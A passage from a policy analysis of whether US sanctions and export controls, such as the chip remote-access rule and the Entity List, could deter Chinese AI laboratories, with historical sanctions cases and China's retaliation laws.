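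In other cases the United States made the opposite mistake and kept up the pressure on countries that had complied. Miller describes several in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under crippling sanctions. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran and restored sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was complying.

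A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years, but Washington repeatedly delayed the promised benefits and North Korea secretly began to enrich uranium. A Chinese laboratory could look at cases like this when deciding whether to trust an American offer to lift penalties.

### How often sanctions succeed

The economist Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues produced the best-known general count of how often sanctions succeed. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer reports that they succeeded in about a third of 224 episodes between 1914 and 2014. He uses what he calls a tolerant standard, counting an episode as a success if the sanctioning state got at least part of what it wanted and sanctions contributed substantially, even if other pressures helped.

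The average hides large differences.

| Kind of episode | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All episodes, 1914–2014 | 34% |
| United States acting alone, 1914–1969 | 53% (10 of 19) |
| United States acting alone, 1970–2014 | 20% (11 of 54) |
| Cordial relations beforehand | 46% |
| Antagonistic relations beforehand | 18% |
| Target is a democracy | 47% |
| Target is an autocracy | 27% |

An American penalty against a Chinese laboratory would fall into the worse group in each of these comparisons. The 18% and 20% figures aren't forecasts for AI, because the episodes range from freeing a political prisoner to overthrowing a government. Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, warns in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the data are qualitative and the cases too varied to generalise from easily.

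Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, argues that even a one-third success rate is far too high. He re-examined an earlier edition of the same data, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. In his reading, force or the threat of it settled 18 of the 40, there is no evidence that the target gave way in 8, another 6 weren't economic sanctions, and 3 were impossible to judge. That leaves 5 successes, or about 4% of the cases. Elliott answered him in the journal *International Security*, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

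Much of the gap between Hufbauer's and Pape's findings arises because Hufbauer asks whether sanctions helped, while Pape asks whether they can succeed alone. Pape's figure therefore matters more for a proposal to use sanctions in place of an AI treaty than for one that would combine them with diplomacy and inspections.

Pape also leaves out trade disputes, where he considers economic pressure routine and sometimes useful. Fining a developer for breaking the rules of a market it sells in is more like a trade dispute than an attempt to change a state's security policy. He treats an embargo on critical goods, the category closest to denying chips, as a separate strategy.

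CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the academic consensus on the success rate at about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions, but about 20% for most targeted ones, such as restrictions on a single sector. Penalties on AI laboratories would usually be targeted, which spares the general population but also gives a government less reason to overrule its own industry.

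All these counts share the weakness Fuhrmann describes, because they start only when a government imposes sanctions. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005*, tried to correct this with a dataset that also covers threats, including those a government never had to carry out. Research using these data supports the idea that threats can succeed by themselves. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites a finding by Bapat and colleagues that threats of severe costs are far more effective than threats of milder ones, and proposes that a government has more leverage over a country it already gives aid to.

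Hufbauer writes that the mere threat of sanctions in the 1970s was enough to turn South Korea and Taiwan away from nuclear weapons. A dataset of threats can capture such cases, but it would still miss those in which a standing power works without a threat, because a government or company reads the law and drops its plans.

### Chinese missile companies

Missile exports are a closer match in one respect, because the United States penalised companies for business that their own government allowed. In 1990 Congress required the president to sanction foreign persons who trade in goods on the Missile Technology Control Regime's control list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions*. China was not a member of the regime, which is an informal arrangement among exporting countries.

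The following year the United States sanctioned two state-owned Chinese exporters for helping Pakistan acquire M-11 missiles. China wanted American satellites and computers, and early in 1992 it promised in writing to follow the regime's guidelines. Washington lifted the sanctions that March. By August 1993 American officials had concluded that M-11 technology was still reaching Pakistan, and they imposed new sanctions. China promised in October 1994 not to export complete ground-to-ground missiles of that class, and the United States lifted the new sanctions too.

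The same thing happened a third time. China made a wider promise in November 2000, the United States sanctioned another Chinese company over Pakistan's missiles in September 2001, and in August 2002 China published its own regulations on missile exports.

The penalties, or China's wish to have them lifted, helped change Chinese policy. In about ten years, China went from rejecting the regime's limits to having an export-control law partly modelled on them. Companies' conduct changed less. Sales of complete missiles seem to have largely stopped, but American officials kept accusing Chinese companies of supplying parts and know-how. Foreign intelligence agencies can detect a missile on a ship much more easily than a shipment of special steel or a visiting engineer. Unsafe training presents the same problem, because they could detect an oversized data centre more easily than a developer's failure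 to run a safety test.

Penalties on private dealers achieved even less. In 2006 the United States froze the assets of a company run by Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman accused of supplying Iran's missile programme. In 2014 American prosecutors charged him with using front companies to keep moving money through US banks. The government behind the state-owned exporters wanted satellites and a better relationship with Washington, but Li's business had little to gain from either. He could also rename a company faster than officials could add it to the sanctions list.

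### Whales and rhino horn

Conservation offences damage something that many countries share, as a dangerous AI system would. The Pelly Amendment of 1971 lets the US president restrict imports from a country whose nationals undermine an international fishery conservation agreement, once the Secretary of Commerce has certified the offence. Congress later extended the law to cover trade in endangered species, and in 1992 it allowed the president to restrict imports of any product. Under the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment of 1979, a country certified over whaling would automatically lose at least half its allowance to fish in American waters.

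Japan valued that allowance highly in the early 1980s. It had formally objected to the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling, and the Commission's rules exempted countries that objected. In 1984 the Reagan administration agreed not to certify Japan if it withdrew the objection and ended commercial whaling by 1988. Conservation groups argued that the law required the government to certify Japan, but the Supreme Court upheld the deal 5–4 in 1986.

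Japan kept the bargain but began hunting whales under permits for scientific research, which the whaling treaty allows. The United States certified Japan in 1988 and withdrew its fishing rights. By then American boats had taken over most of the catch, so Japan had almost nothing left to lose, and the research hunt continued.

Two problems with the whaling penalties would easily carry over to AI. A developer forbidden to train above a threshold might describe its next run as several smaller ones, much as Japan reclassified its whaling as research. The United States had also lost its leverage over Japan for reasons unrelated to whaling, because American fishermen were catching the fish it could have threatened to withhold. Existing chip controls may have similarly used up its leverage over Chinese laboratories.

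Presidents rarely used the import ban. The first came in 1994, when Clinton banned Taiwanese wildlife products over the trade in rhino horn and tiger parts. Taiwan strengthened its wildlife law and its enforcement, and he lifted the ban the next year. His administration had certified China over the same trade but imposed no ban, officially because China had made more progress. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006. American officials certified both countries, but no president restricted their exports, and both kept whaling.

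Taiwan's wildlife trade was worth little, so the ban probably worked as much by embarrassing the government as by costing it money. But Taiwan, the only government to suffer an import ban, depended on the United States for its defence and could hardly retaliate, while larger or better-placed offenders were only warned. A Chinese laboratory might therefore reasonably conclude that a discretionary penalty would not be applied to it.

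### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

The table compares the position of three groups of developers with the conditions that recur in these cases. For American developers, the penalties would come from a foreign state.

| Condition | Evidence from other fields | Developers in China | Developers in the United States | Developers in smaller states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the penalising state | South Korea and Taiwan gave way; Japan did so while it fished in US waters | Partial, and reduced by existing controls | Low towards most states; higher towards a large market such as the EU | Usually high, for chips, cloud services and investment |
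| Threat comes early | Few new nuclear programmes after 1976; poor results once programmes had begun | Too late for existing programmes, but possible for larger future runs | Same as China | Often still possible |
| Clear demand | A nuclear test was unmistakable; "research" whaling exploited a gap | Not yet, as no law states a safety rule for training abroad | Partly, where a foreign market has published rules | Not yet |
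| Few alternatives | Insulated countries continued; missile dealers switched companies | Weak, given domestic chips and state support | Weak, given home customers and suppliers | Mostly holds, unless China or another rival steps in |

Of the four conditions, a clear demand is the only one the penalising government can always meet, since it can write a precise rule whenever it likes. The other three depend heavily on where the developer is and how far it has already got. They mostly don't hold for the leading Chinese laboratories, and the security motive that outweighed the Glenn Amendment's penalties in 1998 may also be present.

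Penalties are much more likely to deter a laboratory that is in a friendly country and hasn't yet begun frontier training. It probably needs American chips and cloud services, and its government has other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. But even this kind of deterrence has to be maintained. Highsmith wrote in 2023 that South Koreans were again discussing whether to acquire nuclear weapons, almost half a century after American pressure had stopped their first attempt.

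Nuclear penalties could do a lot of good by keeping newcomers out, because each additional nuclear state was a danger in itself. With AI, the developers already at the frontier may be the most likely to cause a disaster. A standing penalty could therefore keep out almost all new countries, as the nuclear penalties did, and still leave most of the risk in place.

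## Have US penalties changed what Chinese AI developers do?

The leading Chinese laboratories look like the hardest developers to deter, but they are also the ones the United States has penalised. It has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and since January 2025 it has listed, sanctioned or threatened particular organisations that develop or finance AI. Officials cited military ties, theft, distillation and the diversion of chips as reasons. None of these measures punished unsafe training, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether a safety penalty would deter it.

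### Listings over military ties

The Commerce Department put Zhipu AI, a Beijing company now also known as Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025. The department said Zhipu's research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

That prediction held up fairly well for more than a year. In July 2026, NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* cited research by Britain's AI Security Institute that put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind the best closed models. One likely reason is that the listing made it hard for Zhipu to buy American chips but didn't clearly stop it from renting them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the seller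 ships nothing to the customer. A note from the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes the status of such rentals in third countries as unsettled until November 2026.

In March 2025 the department listed 80 more entities from several countries. It accused 11 in China and one in Taiwan of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for customers close to China's military industry, according to Space Daily. The 12 included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, and subsidiaries of Inspur, a large IT group. CyberScoop reported that officials would usually refuse export licences for the academy and always refuse them for companies working on the fastest supercomputers. Zhipu's case is better evidence about frontier developers, because the company sells its own leading models.

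### The threat against Moonshot

Moonshot AI, another Beijing developer, released a preview of its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Moonshot planned to publish them all on 27 July, which would let anyone download and run the model.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of developing K3 by distilling Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3*, he said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training.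 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that he was considering imposing sanctions on Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.

Bessent had told Fox Business a day earlier that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, as The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports. His remark was not specific to K3. ASCII.jp reports scepticism that Moonshot could have distilled Fable on a large scale in the 15 days between Fable's release on 1 July and K3's preview. But AsiaOne reports that the US government had withdrawn Fable about a month before K3's launch, so some customers must have had access before July, and Moonshot may have had longer than the sceptics assume.

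Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to CTech's *The AI cold war escalates as China and U.S. clash*. That denial leaves open whether Moonshot distilled Fable at all.

Four months later, the threat had still not led Commerce to add Moonshot to the Entity List. Commerce added seven companies on 23 November, all named in Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, and Moonshot is not among them. These were the first additions since October 2025, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*, so Commerce cannot have listed Moonshot in between.

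Washington may have been keeping the penalty in reserve, since imposing it would use up some of its leverage. But other developers could also conclude that a public accusation from the White House need not do them much harm. In the earlier inequality, this would lower q, their estimate of the chance that the government enforces its threats.

### Sanctions over Google's secrets

The United States did impose a penalty on 19 October 2026, but its targets were much less important to frontier AI: Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. Linwei Ding founded Zhisuan in 2023 while still a Google engineer. Evidence at his trial showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential Google documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that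 he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to the Associated Press. The State Department based its sanctions on the theft, so they don't depend on whether Ding was spying for China.

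The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, but MiraclePlus denies ever investing in it. Losing American investors could hurt MiraclePlus, which has backed some of China's most promising start-ups. But MiraclePlus is an investor, and Zhisuan made software to help others train models, so their reaction is weak evidence of what a frontier developer would do.

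The case is a better test of whether an existing power to impose sanctions deters theft. The trade-secrets law took effect in January 2023, and Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer that December, so the prospect of sanctions on his company didn't stop him. That prospect may never have looked serious. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that the October sanctions were only the second use of the law and the first against Chinese entities. A Chinese investor who is offered a share in a similar start-up now has more reason to ask where its technology came from.

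### The rule on rented chips

Chinese frontier developers worry most about the BIS rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and doesn't name any of them. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions on American technology.

The licence requirement for a Chinese customer starts at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the exact threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance".

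BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so a developer can't stay below the limit by renting 700 chips at each of ten linked sites. A new subsidiary in Singapore wouldn't help either, because the rule covers affiliates whose ultimate parent is in China, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Chips already abroad may need a new authorisation if a data centre starts using them for a restricted customer, according to National Law Review.

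BIS also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centres already selling covered services to Chinese developers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS says it will consider each request separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), so the effect will depend heavily on how many licences it grants.

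The rule's effect may also depend on the courts. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control remote computing. A company challenging the rule could cite that support to argue that BIS had exceeded its authority.

The seven new listings came four days after the rule took effect. Six were for Megaspeed, a South-East Asian cloud company that American authorities had been investigating since 2024 over possible diversion of chips to China, and five related companies. The seventh was for Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. According to Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, Commerce cited a significant risk of diversion but did not describe a violation by Apex.

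CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports, citing an unnamed source, that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in South-East Asia. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and said it would seek "all legal avenues" to protect itself. It had recently won an early victory in another case, when a federal judge blocked some of the Pentagon's restrictions linked to the Section 1260H list. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reports that Alibaba also hopes its own chips will limit the long-term damage.

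### How much have Chinese developers slowed down?

The most specific figures on delays come from a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Reuters cited unnamed people familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot, and neither company immediately commented.

Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. The model was to have about 3 trillion parameters, but it was behind schedule, and one source said the new American restrictions could delay its release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

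Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. One source said the company expects these six-month intervals to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, because capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. The same source estimated that K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027.

A slower release cycle can widen the gap with American developers even if every new model is as competitive at launch as before. For example, if each Moonshot flagship launches six months behind a steadily advancing frontier, releasing one every six months keeps the company's best model 6 to 12 months behind. Releasing one a year widens that range to 6 to 18 months.

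So far, penalties account for less of the delay than these forecasts might suggest. The remote-access rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported that GLM-5.5 was late. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved technical safeguards against distillation. The longer delays that sources attribute to the rule are still predictions, and the Moonshot forecast assumes a complete loss of overseas computing.

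The rule's effect on access to chips is easier to see. Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, The Information reported in November. Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries that now need licences, according to the Financial Times. A Reuters story in The Business Times cites both reports.

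### The case that dependence on American chips gives Washington power

Supporters of penalties can point to how far Chinese developers have gone to get Nvidia chips. Alibaba's subsidiary prepaid billions of dollars for computing capacity abroad, which it would hardly have done if equally good capacity had been available in China. Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. Paul Triolo told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough training capacity, and that Moonshot and Alibaba depend on overseas Nvidia chips more than other Chinese developers do.

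Chinese AI has advanced quickly despite years of export controls, but some of that progress may have relied on chips the controls were supposed to withhold. A senior American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip, possibly in breach of the controls, and Kratsios made similar claims about Moonshot. If they are right, the record before November 2026 mostly shows how Chinese developers perform when the controls are poorly enforced, and is much weaker evidence of how they would perform without American chips.

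Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term. He told VOA that limits on remote access would greatly affect pretraining, the long and expensive first stage that gives a flagship model its basic capabilities.

### The case that developers can find a way round

Opponents of penalties can reply that the gap narrowed while the existing penalties were in force. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. However, the estimate covers only cyber tasks and compares the leading freely downloadable Chinese models with closed models. The institute and its American counterpart jointly found K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on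 China*. Chinese developers have clearly come closer on this measure, but that doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because the gap might have closed faster without them.

The substitution of domestic chips for foreign ones is a stronger argument for the longer term. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips, and Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Chan thinks developers that have already adapted to domestic hardware will have a head start, and that the industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Zhipu had more reason than most to prepare because it has been on the Entity List since January 2025. Penalties may therefore have pushed it to become more independent, which would make later penalties less effective.

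Nobody yet knows how quickly this can happen. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" because it should show whether domestic systems can run reliably through long training runs and come close to the performance of leading Western developers. Chan would similarly look at how well Chinese models perform when developers train them entirely on Chinese chips.

Meanwhile, Moonshot has also stepped up its efforts to rent computing power in Europe. The BIS rule applies to data centres there too, so a large contract for advanced American chips would need a licence. Moonshot might still find unconnected suppliers that each stay below the limit, but splitting a training run between them would make it less efficient. Smuggling chips would get around the licence requirement but risk an investigation like the one into Megaspeed.

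Publishing a model's weights gives its developer another kind of protection against penalties. American companies increasingly choose cheaper open models such as K3, according to Axios, so penalizing the developers of these models could also hurt American users. Penalties also can't remove the copies that others have already downloaded. They can make a developer's next model harder to train, but they do little about any danger in the one already released.

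The case for chip restrictions looks stronger in the near term, because Chinese developers cannot quickly replace the computing power they rent abroad. The argument that they will find substitutes becomes more persuasive the longer the restrictions last. Neither argument depends on Chinese developers training more safely.

### Less copying, or copying from someone else?

Bessent's July threat was about distillation, so a drop in distillation would be a fairer sign of success than a delay. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fake accounts. It linked more than 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. In September, after the threat, Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation and attributed them to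 developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

These figures don't suggest that the threat ended the copying. They also don't prove that copying increased twelvefold, because they cover different groups of companies, Anthropic may have become better at spotting distillation, and some of the 200 million exchanges may have happened before July.

By November, according to one of Reuters' sources, Moonshot was finding it increasingly difficult to get training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and had begun distilling models from Google and Meta. If so, safeguards may have reduced its copying from the first two companies, but it kept copying by turning to models that were easier to reach.

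This is evidence for the argument by Semafor's technology editor that governments "can't stop software at the border" and that hardening defences works better. The defences also take effect sooner than chip restrictions. According to Chan, they mainly affect post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks, so they delay intermediate releases first. However, no American company could install an equivalent safeguard against unsafe training, because a foreign laboratory can skip its own tests without access to anyone else's model.

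### Who is asking Chinese developers to train more safely?

According to Axios, the Trump administration considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List because of risks from open models. This was the closest it came to a penalty motivated by safety, but a ban on supplies to a whole laboratory would not specify which precautions the laboratory should take.

Some Chinese developers have nevertheless made safety commitments. Zhipu was among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits set in advance. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments organised by a Chinese industry association. A signature is much weaker evidence than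 a test that outsiders can check. Both sets of commitments came before the Zhipu listing, so it cannot have caused them. American chip controls were already in force, but the US did not offer to relax them in return for such promises.

Chinese domestic policy is a more plausible influence. Since August 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services that could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment. A Chinese developer needs its home market and can't easily ignore the authorities there, whereas an American threat may never be carried out. But the Chinese rules largely concern prohibited content, and a model that meets those content requirements could still be good at attacking computer networks. Obeying the rules would therefore achieve only part of what a safety penalty aims for.

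Outside testing doesn't establish whether US penalties have changed what Chinese developers do, either. The British and American evaluation of K3 shows that governments can examine a Chinese model without penalising its developer, but it measured K3's cyber capabilities, not how carefully Moonshot trained it.

Delays could help safety if developers or governments used the extra months to improve their precautions. They could also harm it, because safety tests take staff and computing power, and a company that is short of chips and late with its flagship model may cut those tests. The reports on Zhipu and Moonshot describe how the companies are looking for chips and training data, but not whether they are using any extra time for safety work.

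Zhipu's history may also make a future safety penalty less convincing. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and the United States listed it eight months later for an unrelated reason. Zhipu therefore has little reason to expect that better testing would protect it from American penalties or get it off the list. The listing could still be justified, since a company can make safety promises and also help an army.

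## How could the penalised country retaliate?

A Chinese laboratory that loses American chips can look for other suppliers, and its government can retaliate. China has been adding laws for this purpose since 2020, and in the past two years it has used nearly all of them in response to foreign measures over chips, tariffs, military ties, forced labour, Iranian oil and arms sales to Taiwan. China has not yet applied them to a safety penalty, but they would probably cover one, because they apply to foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies or harm China's interests, whatever their purpose.

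### China's legal tools

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) created the Unreliable Entity List in September 2020. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) explains that the list is for foreigners who, without a commercial reason, cut off supplies to Chinese companies or discriminate against them. MOFCOM can restrict a listed company's trade and investment in China and bar its staff from the country. It added 14 firms in October 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025), apparently including TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out who made them. Firms that help a foreign government gather evidence about Chinese AI might expect the same treatment.

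The ministry's January 2021 rules are China's blocking statute. They let the ministry forbid anyone in China to comply with a specified foreign sanction, and are used mainly against secondary sanctions, such as US penalties on Chinese companies that trade with Iran.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June 2021. It lets the government put foreigners on a Countermeasures List, and lets Chinese companies sue for damages when someone harms them by obeying foreign sanctions. In March 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted rules that spell out the penalties. According to Digital Policy Alert's *State Council adopted Regulations on Implementation of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2025), they include refusing visas, forbidding transactions and freezing assets, including intellectual property. That December, after a US arms sale to Taiwan, the foreign ministry froze any assets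 that 20 American defence firms held in China and barred ten people from entering the country, as Reuters' *China hits US defence firms with sanctions over arms sales to Taiwan* (2025) reports.

An asset freeze has little effect on a company with no assets in China. Export controls are a much stronger form of retaliation, because China dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals that arms, car and chip companies need. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) can require licences to export minerals and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It can also ban their sale to a particular country or company.

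In April 2026 the State Council added two decrees. Decree 834 restricts the gathering of information about Chinese supply chains. Decree 835 covers any foreign measure that China regards as an improper use of extraterritorial jurisdiction, whether or not it is a sanction. Officials can forbid people to carry out or assist with the measure, put its promoters on a "Malicious Entity List" and raid premises. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds few entirely new legal concepts in the decrees, which mostly organise and extend the older tools.

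China took five years to issue its first order under the 2021 blocking rules but only a month to invoke Decree 835, as Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) points out. It first used the decree against a European Union investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The EU had reportedly told Chinese banks to hand over extensive records held in China, and in May the Ministry of Justice forbade anyone to help the investigation. In August the ministry issued a similar order against an EU investigation of a Chinese e-commerce company that wanted to buy a German electronics retailer.

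Orders like these could weaken a safety law more than sanctions on American companies would. Suppose the law required large developers to file a certificate from a safety tester. If Beijing forbade Chinese laboratories to file one, careful and reckless laboratories would both break the law, and neither could avoid the penalty by training more safely. The penalty might still deny them chips, but it would no longer give them a reason to run the tests.

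Since 15 September 2026, China has also been able to stop individual citizens from leaving the country if they break its technology-export rules in a way that may endanger national industrial or technological security, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). The government had already barred the founders of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up based in Singapore, from leaving while it reviewed the company's sale to an American buyer. It then blocked the sale, as Steptoe recounts.

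### Export controls on AI itself

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 licence requirements. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering their transfers immediately, which no earlier revision of the list had required.

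China would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. It could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. China's commerce ministry said the controls would help prevent misuse and ensure "that AI remains under human control". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw them instead as a response to Western countries' demands for sovereignty over key technologies.

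China has used this list in a dispute before. It added algorithms to the list in 2020, after Washington threatened to ban TikTok to force a sale of the app's American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But as retaliation against American companies, the new controls would be much weaker than a mineral ban, because they would exempt open-source technology and the Chinese models that American companies have been adopting are mostly open.

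The controls might affect Chinese developers more, because deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export. Beijing would therefore gain some control over developers that serve customers from foreign data centres. Sending a closed model to a foreign safety tester might also need permission, depending on how officials define an export.

### Rare earths against the Affiliates Rule

In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which observers widely saw as retaliation for American chip controls. In April 2025, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Its strongest use of these powers came in October 2025.

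On 9 October MOFCOM issued six announcements covering more rare earths, lithium batteries and superhard materials. Some of the controls applied to goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology, as Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) explains. These controls resembled the American foreign direct product rule and could cover a product if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of its value. A MOFCOM spokesman presented the controls partly as a response to the Affiliates Rule, which Washington had issued ten days earlier.

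Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports that President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. He then met Xi Jinping, China's president, in South Korea at the end of the month. According to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), on 7 November China suspended the six announcements for a year, and Washington reportedly agreed to delay the Affiliates Rule.

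The controls on foreign-made goods were not due to start until 1 December (Geopolitechs, 2025), so the most far-reaching part of the package helped to win a concession without taking effect. The episode shows that a US export control can be reversed when the target's government controls something that American factories need. It doesn't show that China can dictate terms, because Beijing made concessions too, perhaps in response to the tariff threat.

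China could restore the full threat of its mineral export controls by letting two suspensions expire. It extended the pause on its rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027, as Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports, and the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute, noted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that general licensing rules and a ban on supplying the US military remain in force.

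The Netherlands had a similar experience that autumn. On 30 September 2025 its government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. Four days later, China's commerce ministry stopped Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting some finished components, which alarmed European carmakers. In November the Dutch government suspended its order, citing progress in talks with Beijing, but a Dutch court kept its own measures in place, including the suspension of Nexperia's chief executive. The law firm Morrison Foerster, which traces these events, adds that the Chinese owner is now suing Nexperia and its managers in China for about $1.2 billion.

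### The listings that Washington held back

Chinese retaliation also seems to have protected companies that US officials had already decided to penalise. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a June Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, cites people familiar with the matter. In 2025 the interagency committee that controls the Entity List approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but the Commerce Department never published the additions.

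The stated grounds had nothing to do with unsafe training. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, and of trying to get advanced American chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. Other companies had supplied parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland, or made drones and robot dogs for the Chinese military. At least 75 of the Chinese companies awaiting listing worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Officials had also identified but not listed dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

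According to the sources, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, had avoided adding Chinese companies to the Entity List since late 2025 because he feared escalating tensions with Beijing. By June, Commerce had gone longer without adding to the list than at any time in more than a decade. The department did not directly explain the delay but said it used many tools, including the Entity List, every day.

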